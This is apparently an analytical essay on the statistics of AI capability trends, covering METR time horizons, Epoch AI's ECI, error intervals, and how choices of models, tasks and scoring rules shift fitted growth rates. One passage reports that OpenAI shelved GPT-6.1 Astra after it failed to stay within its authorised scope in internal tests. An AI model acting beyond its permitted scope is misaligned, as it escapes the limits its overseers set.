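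Accurate predictions of later models are better evidence than a close in-sample fit. However, the earliest ECI and METR windows ended before there were any reasoning models to fit a second line to, so the split's advantage has to come from later windows, which overlap heavily. The researchers also knew by 2026 that reasoning models had done well, so their choice to split the data at reasoning models was not independent of the results.

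The ranking below first place is even less certain. To find curves close to the best, the researchers dropped one observation at a time, or a tenth of the data in versions with daily values. A curve joined the "best-performing" set if it beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these trials. Epoch AI calls this an approximate technique, not a formal statistical test. With 20 or fewer observations, one trial is at least 5% of the total, so a curve qualifies if removing any single model puts it ahead. Even so, dropping one model changes the data much less than a fresh set of models would, so the set may still leave out the right curve.

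Several curves that bend upwards also did well, so the researchers could not determine a precise growth rate. The choice of curve makes a large difference to forecasts, because the reasoning split implies steady growth at the new rate, while the quadratic keeps accelerating and the hyperbola reaches infinity on a particular date.

The comparison was designed to look for acceleration, so it is poorly suited to finding a slowdown. None of the eight curves has a ceiling, and five of them can bend only upwards. On a series that is slowing down, those five can at most flatten into something close to a straight line. The reasoning split can't show a slowdown among reasoning models, because it gives them all one line. That leaves the piecewise line, which allows only one kind of slowdown, a sudden change from one steady rate to another.

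On WeirdML, a straight line beat seven alternatives. This is evidence against acceleration but only weak evidence against a slowdown, because five of those alternatives would have lost to the line, or at best tied with it, even if growth had been gradually slowing.

To test for a slowdown, someone could reuse the design but let c be negative in the quadratic and the log-augmented line, and add a saturating curve. The wider choice of curves would cause new false alarms, because a saturating curve can fit a ceiling to a series when only its last two or three scores are low. The sigmoid of February 2026 fitted a ceiling even though the last scores were not low.

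## Random error in each model's score

Each model's score is an estimate with its own error, but a trend line fitted to the scores alone ignores that error. METR estimates GPT-5's time horizon at 214 minutes, with a 95% interval from 117 to 480. How much these errors affect the estimated growth rate depends on whether different models' scores are wrong in the same direction.

### From attempts to a time horizon

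METR first assigns each task a length, using the method described in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). Skilled people are timed as they attempt the task, and its length is the geometric mean of the successful times. If nobody succeeded or nobody tried, METR's researchers estimate the length.

Each AI model then attempts each task about eight times, and METR counts every attempt as a success or a failure. A computer finds the horizon h and the slope β that make these results most probable under METR's logistic formula. The formula is easiest to read in terms of odds, with t as the task's length:

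odds of success = (h / t)^β

METR's figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet imply a horizon of about an hour and a β of about 1. The model's odds of success are therefore 4 to 1 (80%) on a 15-minute task, 1 to 1 (50%) on a one-hour task, and 1 to 4 (20%) on a four-hour task.

Some tasks are variants of one another, such as crosswords of different sizes. METR groups tasks into families of 1 to 20 and gives each task in a family of n a weight of 1/√n. A family of 16 then counts as much as four unrelated tasks, which is a compromise between counting it as 16 and counting it as one.

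### The bootstrap over families, tasks and attempts

METR's intervals come from a hierarchical bootstrap. The computer draws task families at random with replacement, then tasks within each drawn family, then attempts within each drawn task. It fits the formula to the drawn attempts and repeats this thousands of times. The interval covers the middle 95% of the resulting horizons.

Resampling only the attempts would make the intervals far too narrow, because repeated attempts by one model at one task usually have the same result. The intervals mainly measure how much the horizon would differ if METR had used a new set of similar tasks.

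| Model | Horizon | 95% interval | Lower end | Upper end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 min | 32 to 106 | ÷ 1.9 | × 1.8 |
| o3 | 121 min | 74 to 201 | ÷ 1.6 | × 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 214 min | 117 to 480 | ÷ 1.8 | × 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 min | 170 to 729 | ÷ 1.9 | × 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, older tasks | 289 min | 110 to 1,268 | ÷ 2.6 | × 4.4 |

A rough formula explains why the error is about a factor of two. Suppose there are m tasks for every doubling of task length, spread evenly around the horizon, and a model either always solves a given task or never does. The standard error of the horizon, in doublings, is then

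SE ≈ 1 / √(m × b)

where b is the fall in the log-odds of success for each doubling of task length (0.69 when β is 1). With seven tasks per doubling, the standard error is 0.45 doublings, so the 95% interval extends by a factor of about 1.9 each way. Reducing the error to 0.1 doublings would take about 145 tasks per doubling.

This assumes tasks on both sides of the horizon. If the longest task is as long as the horizon, the same calculation gives a standard error 2.2 times as large. Successes on shorter tasks show that the curve is falling, but without failures on longer tasks they don't establish how steeply it falls, and the point where it crosses 50% depends on that steepness.

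The intervals widen for the strongest models, especially at the upper end, because few of METR's tasks are close in length to its longest, which take about 30 hours. When METR increased its tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, the upper end of Opus 4.5's interval fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times.

### Fourteen tasks between one and four hours

In late 2025, critics pointed out that METR's original set had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, even though the best models had horizons in that range for most of the year. They argued that a model could move up the chart by solving one or two more tasks, and that nobody should base forecasts or investments on so few tasks.

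The arithmetic supports them on short-term changes. Fourteen tasks over two doublings of length is seven tasks per doubling, so under the same assumptions as before, solving one more task raises the horizon by a seventh of a doubling, or about 10%. At the 2025 pace of one doubling every 120 days, that increase equals 17 days of progress.

METR's defenders reply, also correctly, that the fit uses tasks of every length and that the long-term trend covers a huge range. The horizon grew from 2 seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for o3, which is nearly 12 doublings, so an error of one doubling at either end would change the average growth rate by less than 10%. During 2025 the record horizon doubled only 2.4 times, so the same error would change the growth rate by about 40%.

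A METR author gave a similar calculation in the discussion of *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*. (HCAST is the collection that most of METR's longer tasks come from.) Keeping only 32 of the original 170 tasks makes the error bars √(170/32), or 2.3, times as wide. Keeping only a third of the time span triples the width of the error bars on the growth rate, so the two changes together make those error bars 6.9 times as wide.

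More tasks would help, but they are expensive. By the time of that discussion, METR had spent over $150,000 on timing people.

### Errors that models share

Models attempt the same tasks, so their errors are correlated. Tasks that take people equally long can differ greatly in how hard they are for AI. If METR happens to choose two-hour tasks that are easy for AI, every model good enough to attempt them will look better than it should. For this reason, Kwa and colleagues were more confident in the slope of the trend than in any one model's horizon.

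The four records of 2025 fit this explanation. Their intervals imply standard errors of roughly 0.4 to 0.5 doublings, but the records scatter around their fitted line by only 0.34 doublings. This is weak evidence, because with only four models, independent errors would produce a scatter this small about 40% of the time.

Shared errors matter a great deal when comparing two models. Opus 4.5's measured horizon is 1.5 times GPT-5's. The standard error of the gap, in doublings, is

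SE of gap = √(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2 × r × SE₁ × SE₂)

where r is the correlation between the two errors. With standard errors of 0.52 and 0.54, taken from the published intervals, the result depends heavily on r:

| Correlation of errors | SE of the gap | 95% interval for Opus 4.5's horizon divided by GPT-5's |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 doublings | 0.5 to 4.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.53 doublings | 0.7 to 3.1 |
| 0.9 | 0.24 doublings | 1.1 to 2.1 |

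Only the last interval excludes 1, the value for two equal models. Kwa and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.73 between the tasks that different models complete, but that can't be used for r, because much of it arises from all models doing worse on longer tasks, which METR's formula already accounts for. In METR's later note on the limits of the measure, one of the main researchers wrote that error bars for comparisons between models are only "a bit smaller" than for single models.

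### When a shared error bends the trend

A shared error leaves the growth rate unchanged if it multiplies every horizon by the same factor. For example, averaging human times with the ordinary mean instead of the geometric mean would raise every horizon by about 25% if it affected all tasks equally.

An error that grows with ability changes the slope. Suppose the true horizons of the four 2025 records were lower than METR's estimates by 0%, 10%, 20% and 30%, in order of release. The fitted doubling time would be 154 days instead of 120. The scatter around the line would hardly change, so the t interval for the slope, which is based on that scatter, would not account for this error.

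An error that affects only the newest models can create or hide a bend at the point where people look for a slowdown. The lengths of METR's longest tasks are a likely source of such errors. METR had human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and the other lengths are estimates. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* reports that METR listed the easy version of the contributor's task at 18 hours and the hard version at 10.

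The contributor also repeated the original analysis using only the tasks that people had completed under timed conditions, and the forecasts barely changed. One likely reason is that early models almost never solved the long tasks, so errors in those tasks' lengths had little effect on the horizons. The errors have a larger effect once models start solving those tasks.

The direction of the error is uncertain. If the estimated task lengths are too long, they exaggerate the growth of the strongest models. But METR's timed lengths may be too short because they exclude failed attempts, and often more than half of the attempts at long tasks failed. Kwa and colleagues thought this might lead them to underestimate the pace of improvement.

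### Overlapping intervals and paired comparisons

The intervals for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 overlap from 170 to 480 minutes, which leaves open whether the models differ. Intervals that don't overlap are good evidence of a difference. Two 95% intervals that just touch correspond to a p-value of about 0.006 if the errors are independent and equal in size, and the evidence is stronger if the errors are positively correlated.

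A paired comparison shows more directly whether two models differ. The analyst subtracts one model's success rate from the other's on each task, then tests whether the average difference is zero. Task difficulty affects both models, so most of its effect cancels out.

Suppose two models attempt the same 100 tasks. Both solve 55, both fail 25, only the first solves 5, and only the second solves 15, so their scores are 60% and 70%. A test that treats the scores as separate samples gives a p-value of 0.14 for the difference. An exact paired test, which uses only the 20 tasks on which the models differ, gives 0.04.

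METR used paired tests when it switched the software that runs models on tasks from Vivaria to Inspect. On the same tasks, o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes (49 to 171) with Vivaria and 78 minutes (39 to 150) with Inspect. The intervals overlap almost completely, but o3 did significantly better with Vivaria in a paired t-test. METR's intervals include uncertainty from the choice of tasks, which was irrelevant here because the tasks were the same.

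Pairing two models' scores by task is appropriate when both models attempted the same tasks under the same conditions and the question is which one does better. If the tasks come in families, the analyst should average the score differences within each family and compare those averages, since related tasks aren't separate evidence.

In a bootstrap test for a slowdown, each round should draw one set of tasks, recalculate every model's horizon on that set and then fit the trend. Errors that affect all models equally then cancel out, but errors that affect only strong models still widen the interval. METR calculates each model's interval with a separate bootstrap, so an analyst can't calculate the uncertainty of a gap or a slope from those intervals without knowing how the models' errors are correlated.

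That procedure still leaves out the uncertainty from having so few models. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) instead resamples the models 10,000 times, so its bands cover variation between models but not the choice of tasks. A complete interval would cover both sources of uncertainty.

### METR's sensitivity study

In March 2026 Alexander Barry published *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, which examined for METR how much the horizons depend on the method of analysis. It followed the discovery of a mistake in METR's regularization, a penalty that discourages extreme values of a fitted parameter.

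METR had mistakenly been penalizing large values of β, which made every success curve a little too flat. A strong model succeeds on most tasks, so flattening its curve moves its 50% point to longer tasks. Correcting the mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. For weak models the penalty tended to lower the horizon, so the errors at both ends of the series exaggerated growth.

The logistic fit is also sensitive to failures on short, easy tasks. If the curve predicts a 99.9% chance of success on a task, a failure reduces the fit ten times as much as a failure on a task with a predicted 50% chance. Fitting therefore flattens the whole curve, which raises the predicted chance of failure on short tasks.

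Barry showed that a model's 50% horizon can fall when its results improve. When he changed all of Claude Opus 4.6's results on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to successes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 because the curve became steeper. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours.

He then tried other success curves, including ones that allow more failures on easy tasks and ones with no fixed shape. Reasonable alternatives lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%. A logistic curve with the same slope for every model best predicted results on held-out task families, and it gave Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 8 hours 20 minutes.

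In the analysis, Barry was least sure about the noise in the task lengths. He estimated that 80% of individual human times are within a factor of about three of the task's true length, and that 80% of researchers' estimates are within a factor of four. The longest tasks in a noisy list tend to have overestimated lengths, because an upward error makes a task more likely to appear at the top. This probably inflates the horizons of the best models.

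Barry estimated the effect with a method called SIMEX, short for "simulate and extrapolate". It adds extra noise to the task lengths, measures how the horizon changes, and extends that relationship backwards to zero noise:

horizon with added noise / observed horizon = e^(kλ)

Here λ is the added noise as a multiple of the noise already present, and k is a fitted constant. Setting λ to −1 removes the original noise, so the corrected horizon is the observed horizon times e^(−k). For Opus 4.6, adding noise equal to the original (λ = 1) raised the fitted horizon by 57%, so dividing the observed 11 hours 59 minutes by 1.57 gives a corrected horizon of 7 hours 38 minutes.

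This correction is very uncertain. In individual simulations, adding a similar amount of noise increased the horizon by anywhere from 0% to 150%. Barry couldn't rule out a true reduction of anywhere from 0% to 60%. A simpler check, capping all task lengths at eight hours, lowered recent horizons by only 10–15%.

Barry found that reasonable choices generally kept the horizons within METR's published intervals, and he considered the selection of tasks a larger source of uncertainty. This is less reassuring for the trend than for individual models, because most of these choices affect Opus 4.6 more than older models and so can bend the trend even if every horizon stays within its interval.

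The slowdown that some people suspected after o3 is a good example. The three records from o3 to Opus 4.5 had a fitted doubling time of 158 days, and adding Opus 4.6 shortened it to 122. The table shows how that second figure changes with Opus 4.6's horizon if the other three scores stay the same:

| Treatment of Opus 4.6 | Horizon | Doubling time from o3 to Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| METR's published figure | 11 h 59 min | 122 days |
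| All tasks under 15 minutes counted as successes | about 9 h | 142 days |
| Same slope for every model | about 8 h 20 min | 149 days |
| SIMEX noise correction | 7 h 38 min | 157 days |

With the noise correction, Opus 4.6 no longer removes the apparent slowdown. These doubling times are rough, because a full reanalysis would change the other models' scores too. It would probably lower Opus 4.5's horizon, which would make the fitted growth even slower. But four models are too few to show that growth slowed, and the difference between doubling times of 122 and 157 days is well within the uncertainty of such a short series.

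### Fitting everything at once

In the second stage of its analysis, METR fits a line through the models' horizons. The fit gives every model equal weight, even though some horizons are much more precise than others, and does not account for errors the horizons share.

A joint model such as Moss's treats every AI model's failure on a task as evidence that the task is harder than its length suggests, so it accounts for the shared error directly. Moss found a doubling time of 4.3 months, with a 95% interval of 3.7 to 5.1. METR's two-stage estimate for growth since 2023 is also 4.3 months, with an interval of 3.5 to 5.3.

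The two approaches disagree much more about absolute levels. METR put Opus 4.5's 80% horizon, the length of task it completes 80% of the time, at 42 minutes, while Moss put it at about 5. A statistician who works with METR built another Bayesian model, which gave 80% horizons about twice METR's for recent AI models. Moss found that his much lower figures delayed the predicted milestones by only about a year, because his correction lowers all the horizons by a similar factor.

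Moss fitted the trend together with the models' abilities. If the newest AI model has few informative results, this may pull its estimated ability towards the assumed trend and hide a real slowdown. Nguyen and Fithian avoided this by leaving release dates out of their joint model. Their ability scores, once put on METR's scale, matched METR's log horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996). The simpler method therefore seems good enough for estimating growth, although both methods treat task lengths as known, so errors in those lengths could affect both.

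### Benchmarks with few questions

Most benchmarks report a percentage instead of a time horizon. The usual error bar comes from the normal distribution, with p as the share of correct answers and N as the number of questions:

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / N)

*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) tested this formula on simulated benchmarks with known success rates. The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the normal approximation for large samples. With 100 questions, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true rate 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions they contained it less often. The ordinary bootstrap was also unreliable.

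They recommend two simple replacements. The Wilson interval includes every true success rate that a standard test would not reject given the observed score. The Bayesian interval starts by treating all success rates as equally likely, then updates on the results. Here is how the three compare on a benchmark with 20 questions:

| Correct answers | Normal approximation | Wilson | Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|
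| 10 of 20 | 28% to 72% | 30% to 70% | 30% to 70% |
| 19 of 20 | 85% to 105% | 76% to 99% | 76% to 99% |
| 20 of 20 | 100% to 100% | 84% to 100% | 84% to 100% |

The methods give nearly the same intervals for scores in the middle of the range. Near the top, the normal approximation can give an interval that extends above 100%, and for a perfect score its interval has zero width. This is a problem for tests of a slowdown, because the best models often score close to 100% on older benchmarks.

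Related questions, such as several about the same passage of text, make the problem worse. The standard correction adjusts the error bar for such groups, but Bowyer and colleagues found that it also gave overly narrow intervals on small benchmarks. They favour a Bayesian model in which the success rate varies between groups.

High reliability is especially hard to measure. A model with a true success rate of 99% would get 300 out of 300 tasks right about 5% of the time. In the note on the limits of time horizons, METR estimated that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of task lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty.

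Small benchmarks also contribute little information to an index such as the ECI. For a model that gets 19 of 20 questions right, the Wilson interval runs from 1.2 to 4.7 in log-odds. On a benchmark with an ECI slope of 0.1, that range equals 35 ECI points, or two and a half years of growth at 14 points a year.

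## How the choice of models changes the trend

A trend also depends on which models it includes. Analysts usually keep only record-setting models, which makes a stall hard to detect. When progress stops, no model beats the record, so the series gains no points and the fitted line doesn't change.

The twelve ECI records up to April 2026 have a slope of 13.6 points a year. If no model had beaten the last record for a year, the slope would still have been 13.6 in April 2027.

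### Counting the days since the last record

One remedy is to test the wait itself. Epoch AI counts 17 models that took the lead in the ECI from February 2024 to June 2026, about 0.6 a month. If new leaders arrive at random at a constant rate of r a month, the probability of seeing none in t months is

P = e^(−r × t)

This gives about 0.16 for three months and 0.05 for five. The calculation uses only the order of the scores, so it works on any scale. But it can detect only a near-plateau, because models that improve half as fast still set records.

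Releases are not randomly timed, though. A company needs months to build a successor, which spaces out its releases, but rivals sometimes launch together, as Anthropic and OpenAI did with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex on 5 February 2026. The spacing seems to have the larger effect in the ECI. The gaps between records average about 50 days with a standard deviation of about 25, whereas random timing would make the two roughly equal. A gamma distribution, which allows for this regularity, makes long waits much less likely than random timing would.

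The trend also depends on where the count starts. GPT-4 led for 352 days, until February 2024, and a count that starts when its lead ended leaves out the longest wait for a new leader on record.

| Assumption | No record for three months | No record for five months |
|---|---|---|
| Random timing, counted from February 2024 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Regular timing, counted from February 2024 | 0.07 | 0.002 |
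| Random timing, counted from March 2023 | 0.27 | 0.12 |

The 0.002 figure is unreliable because it is extrapolated from about 16 gaps, none longer than 98 days. A five-month wait would be a reason to examine the other evidence more closely, but it wouldn't be enough to show that progress had stalled.

On 1 September 2026, the newest record in Epoch AI's table was Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had released 84 days earlier. If records had arrived at random times since February 2024, the probability of a wait at least that long would be 0.19. But in the June edition of the table, Fable 5 scored 161.0, just below GPT-5.5 Pro at 161.3. By September, Fable 5 had 162.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro had 161.7. If Fable 5 had stayed below GPT-5.5 Pro, the wait would have been 131 days and the probability 0.07.

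Epoch AI refits all the scores as it adds new results, so two models can switch order from one version of its table to the next. GPT-5.2 was two points below Gemini 3 Pro in an earlier table and slightly above it in both later ones.

### Lucky scores and small steps

A model is more likely to set a record if its measured score happens to be too high. Suppose ten equally capable models come out one after another, and their scores differ only by random error. On average, about 2.9 of them will set a record, counting the first (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/10). So even without any progress, there would be about two new records after the first, and each would restart the count of days since the last record.

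Luck in record scores can also distort the trend. If random error has a standard deviation of one point, the best of two equal models scores 0.6 points too high on average, and the best of ten scores 1.5 points too high. If a field grows from two serious competitors to ten in a year, its top score therefore rises by almost a point on average from luck alone. After one unusually lucky score, progress seems to stall until a later model beats the inflated record.

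Epoch AI counts any increase, however small, as a change of leader, and notes that several leads would last longer if only statistically significant increases counted. GPT-5 Pro beat GPT-5 by half a point. Without that record, GPT-5's lead would have lasted 103 days instead of 61 and been the longest since GPT-4's.

It helps to look separately at how often records are set and how much each one improves on the last. *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning* (Erdil and Sevilla, 2023) does this for computer-game speed records and machine-learning benchmarks. On the benchmarks, the typical gain in log-odds from the nth improvement was roughly proportional to n^(−0.57), so the fourth improvement was about 45% as large as the first.

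Progress can keep its pace with smaller steps if they come often enough to compensate. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* describes recent jumps in the ECI as faster but smaller than those of the GPT-4 period. From September 2024 to April 2026 there were 11 steps averaging 2.2 points each, or 6.8 steps and about 15 points a year. An analyst who looked only at the size of each step could easily mistake these smaller, more frequent steps for a stall.

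### Leaving out the Pro versions

OpenAI sells "Pro" versions of its models, which use more computing power to answer each question. Five of the twelve ECI records are Pro versions: o3-pro before GPT-5's release and four others after it. With all twelve records, growth rises from 14.3 to 18.3 points a year after GPT-5. If we leave out the Pro versions and count the ordinary versions that set records in their absence, growth falls from 14.5 to 12.0 points a year. Leaving out the Pro versions therefore turns an apparent speed-up into an apparent slowdown, though neither change is significant.

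In the June table, the advantage of the Pro versions grew from 0.5 points for GPT-5 to 1.0 for GPT-5.2, 1.7 for GPT-5.4 and 2.7 for GPT-5.5. Some of the later growth in the full set therefore came from the extra gains OpenAI got by using more compute for each answer.

Deleting models also lowers the record that others have to beat, so the analyst has to rebuild the list of records from the full table. Without the Pro versions, Claude Opus 4.7 becomes a record in April 2026, at 156.31 against 156.22 for GPT-5.4. Adding this record makes growth look slower, because Opus 4.7 was hardly better than a model released six weeks earlier. Fable 5 then becomes a record in June. Grok 4 ties with o3 at 147.10, so it counts as a record only if the rule includes ties.

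The table repeats the test at GPT-5's release for different sets of records, using both editions of the scores.

| Scores | Records included | Growth up to GPT-5 | Growth after | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June | All, to April 2026 | 14.3 | 18.3 | 0.13 |
| June | No Pro, list not rebuilt | 14.5 | 12.0 | 0.42 |
| June | No Pro, rebuilt to April | 14.5 | 10.1 | 0.16 |
| June | No Pro, rebuilt to June | 14.5 | 12.4 | 0.45 |
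| September | All, to April 2026 | 14.0 | 19.8 | 0.047 |
| September | All, to June 2026 | 14.0 | 18.3 | 0.07 |
| September | No Pro, rebuilt to April | 14.4 | 13.5 | 0.78 |
| September | No Pro, rebuilt to June | 14.4 | 16.3 | 0.48 |

The first and fifth rows contain the same twelve models, but Epoch AI had revised the scores, mostly by less than a point, and moved one release date by six days. These changes lowered the p-value from 0.13 to just under 0.05. Someone who had only the September edition and stopped at April could have reported a statistically significant acceleration.

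Including Pro versions makes sense when measuring what the best available AI can do at any price. Excluding them gives a fairer comparison over time when measuring how quickly models improve at similar cost, although ordinary versions also differ in how much computing power they use.

The full set isn't quite consistent either. Epoch AI's June table lists o1-pro and Grok 4 Heavy, two high-compute versions released before GPT-5, but has no ECI score for either. If Grok 4 Heavy had scored 151, neither GPT-5 nor GPT-5 Pro would count as a record.

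### Epoch AI's four selection modes

To check that its comparison of curves did not depend on one way of picking models, Epoch AI prepared the data in four ways.

| Mode | Which data it uses | What it corrects | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| State of the art on release | Models that beat every earlier one | Keeps weak and small models out of the frontier trend | Misses a stall and favours lucky scores |
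| Named releases | Main numbered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind | Keeps major models that failed to set a record | Depends on what companies call their models and misses other companies |
| Daily maximum | The best score so far, repeated for each day | Turns a wait into a flat stretch | Makes more frequent releases look like faster progress |
| Daily interpolated | A straight line between each record and the next | Removes most of the effect of release frequency | Has no data after the newest record |

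The daily maximum is the only one of the four choices that shows a stall while no new models are coming out. A line fitted to it, using the June scores up to April 2026, has a slope of 14.0 points a year. If the record had then stood for a year, that slope would have dropped to 10.8, while the slope of the line through the records would have stayed at 13.6.

However, the daily maximum depends on how often companies release models. Suppose the best model a company could release improves steadily by one point a month. If it releases a model every six months, its best public model is on average three months old and so three points behind. With monthly releases, it is only half a point behind. Switching from six-monthly to monthly releases therefore raises the average daily maximum by 2.5 points, which looks like an acceleration during the switch. A move to less frequent releases would look like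 a slowdown.

Interpolation mostly removes this effect, because it assumes that capability rose gradually between releases. But it can fill a gap only after a model sets the next record, so it doesn't help with an ongoing stall.

The daily versions also contain hundreds of data points made from a dozen models, so treating the days as independent would give a standard error that is much too small.

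A list of named releases is the best complement to a list of records when companies keep releasing models that disappoint. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol came out in July 2026 and scored 161.6 and 161.1, slightly below Fable 5's record. Including them shows that two major models came within 1.5 points of the record without beating it, which is more informative than a list of records with no entries for that summer.

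### Start dates and kinds of model

Epoch AI reports that the frontier for reasoning models has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. The figure for non-reasoning models depends heavily on where the series starts. The series begins with GPT-4 in March 2023, and the next record, Claude 3 Opus, came almost a year later and scored only 0.3 points higher. Starting with Claude 3 Opus raises the growth of non-reasoning models from 6.4 to 10.8 points a year, which reduces the ratio of reasoning to non-reasoning growth from 2.2 to about 1.3.

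Leaving GPT-4 out of the main analysis is hard to justify, because the lull after its release was real. But GPT-4 was unusually good when it came out, so it is as awkward a starting point as o3. Including earlier models would help settle which starting point is more typical, but Epoch AI's public index doesn't score models from before 2023.

The trend also depends on which date is used for each model. For o3, Epoch AI's June table lists both the demonstration in December 2024 and the release four months later. If the demonstrated version was as good as the released one, o3 set its record before Gemini 2.5 Pro came out, and Gemini drops off the list of record-setting models. Growth up to GPT-5 then falls from 14.3 to 12.5 points a year, and the wait for a better model after o3 becomes 172 days, the longest since GPT-4's lead. Release dates are the safer default, since nobody outside the company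 can test a model that has only been demonstrated.

Mixing reasoning and non-reasoning models can create a false appearance of either acceleration or decline. A single line fitted to both groups makes the one-time jump that came with reasoning models look like faster growth. The apparent decline can come from the order of releases. OpenAI released o1, a reasoning model that scored 142.7, in December 2024, and GPT-4.5, a non-reasoning model that scored 137.6, in February 2025. In a list of OpenAI's named releases, this looks like a five-point fall, although the company could still build a model as good as o1.

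Fitting separate lines avoids this problem but requires a rule for sorting the models. Epoch AI treats every model after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model "for simplicity". This doesn't affect its trend as long as the non-reasoning models released since then are too weak to set records. It could matter more for a trend fitted to a list of named releases.

### Models without a score

Some capable models never enter the series. The ECI excludes models with results on fewer than four benchmarks, and METR sometimes skips a release because its capacity is limited. By May 2026, METR had not measured GPT-5.5, whose Pro version was then leading the ECI.

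Missing models distort the trend more if the strongest models are the most likely to be missing. METR publishes a figure only when it is confident in the estimate, and that confidence is harder to reach for a model that solves most of the available tasks. METR also gives priority to models whose evaluation will inform an assessment of risks from autonomous AI, which could have the opposite effect by favouring strong models.

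Even models that METR measures can take more than two months to appear on its chart. An evaluation takes about a thousand runs and usually at least one to two weeks, but publication often takes longer. GPT-5.4 reached the chart 36 days after its release, GPT-5.2 after 55 days and Gemini 3 Pro after 77. A two-month gap at the end of the chart may therefore mean only that METR hasn't finished evaluating the newest models. A waiting-time test on METR's data should end at the latest release date for which METR has had time to evaluate new models.

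Companies also keep some models from the public. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), selected partners used Claude Mythos Preview to find software vulnerabilities before its public release. METR added an early version to its chart in May 2026, but the ECI table from June lists that version without a score. METR's series therefore includes an exceptional model that the ECI series omits, which could make their recent trends disagree even if both measured capability perfectly.

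GPT-6.1 Astra is a clearer case because OpenAI had planned to release it to the public in October 2026. In September, Reuters reported, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the release after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. If public results then showed no improvement for a few months, this decision could be the reason, and the delay would be weak evidence about whether OpenAI could still build better models.

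We can't add GPT-6.1 Astra to the series as a record because it has no public score to show that it was one. How to treat the missing model depends on what the analyst wants to measure. If the trend is meant to track AI that the public can use, a shelved model is a real delay and the full wait counts. The public series is incomplete as a measure of the capability that exists inside companies, and only internal data, such as those METR used in its assessment of Anthropic, can fill the gap.

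### Fixing the rule first

These choices give an analyst plenty of room to find a preferred result, even by accident. The best protection is to write the rule down before looking at the recent scores:

1. State whether the question is about the best public model at any price, models of similar cost, or everything that companies have built.
2. Choose the start date, the edition of the scores and the date to use for each model. Decide how to treat Pro versions, ties, and records that win by less than the measurement error.
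3. Apply the rule to the full table of models, and rebuild the list of records after every exclusion.
4. Report the number of days since the last record, along with any major models that are unscored or held back.
5. Repeat the analysis under every other reasonable rule and publish all the results, including those that point the other way.

Trying alternative rules is a search, like scanning for a break date, so the p-value of 0.047 is weaker evidence as the smallest of eight than it would be alone. The estimated change in growth ranges from a fall of 4.5 points a year to a rise of 5.7. Growth rose in both editions of the scores when the Pro versions were included, and fell in four of the five analyses that left them out, though none of those falls was significant.

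An analyst who has already seen the charts can still set a rule for which future models to include, and follow it when those models are released.

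## How the choice of tasks and scoring rules changes the trend

The choice of tasks can change a trend as much as the choice of models can. METR's switch to a new task set in January 2026 is a good test of this because METR scored several models on both sets.

### The same models on two sets of tasks

The old set had 170 tasks. METR added 73, removed 15 and edited 53, which left 228. It generally removed or edited tasks because the instructions were confusing, the scoring code had errors, or a model could pass without doing the work. With the new set, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days, so growth looked 26% faster.

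| Model | Horizon on old tasks | Horizon on new tasks | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 min | 3.5 min | −35% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 min | 3.6 min | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 min | 60 min | +7% |
| o3 | 94 min | 121 min | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 min | 214 min | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 min | 320 min | +11% |

A line through only these six models gives a doubling time of 172 days on the old tasks and 137 on the new ones. That is almost the same difference as with all the models, so little of the change seems to come from METR scoring fewer models the second time. About three quarters of the change in slope comes from the two versions of GPT-4. Most of the apparent speed-up in recent growth therefore came from new scores for models more than two years old.

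METR also switched to new evaluation software, but this explains little of the change in horizons. When it ran three models on the new tasks with both programs, the horizons barely differed (116 and 119 minutes for o3). METR thinks the new tasks have a slightly different spread of difficulty because it had no rigid rule for selecting them.

The new tasks also widened the gap between recent and long-run growth. METR did not rerun GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 and kept their old horizons in the series. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but growth since 2023 rose from 1.2 times the long-run rate on the old tasks to 1.5 times on the new ones.

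The new tasks had an even larger effect on the pattern within 2025:

| Period | Doubling time on old tasks | Doubling time on new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet to o3 | 68 days | 50 days |
| o3 to GPT-5 | 204 days | 137 days |
| GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.5 | 102 days | 188 days |

Growth slows at each step on the new tasks, but on the old tasks it slows after o3 and then recovers. Whether growth slowed steadily in 2025 therefore depends on which tasks are used. The fitted doubling time for the whole year hardly changes, at 124 days on the old tasks and 120 on the new ones.

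### Why the published intervals don't settle the difference

METR's 95% interval for the doubling time since 2023 was 129 to 211 days on the old tasks and 107 to 161 on the new ones. The new estimate of 131 days is just inside the old interval, but that doesn't show that the difference is only noise.

But each interval covers the estimates that METR might get with an entirely new set of tasks, and the two sets share 155 tasks, 102 of them unedited. If a shared task favours recent models, it makes growth look faster in both estimates, so its effect largely cancels out when they are compared. The uncertainty in the difference is therefore smaller than the two intervals suggest.

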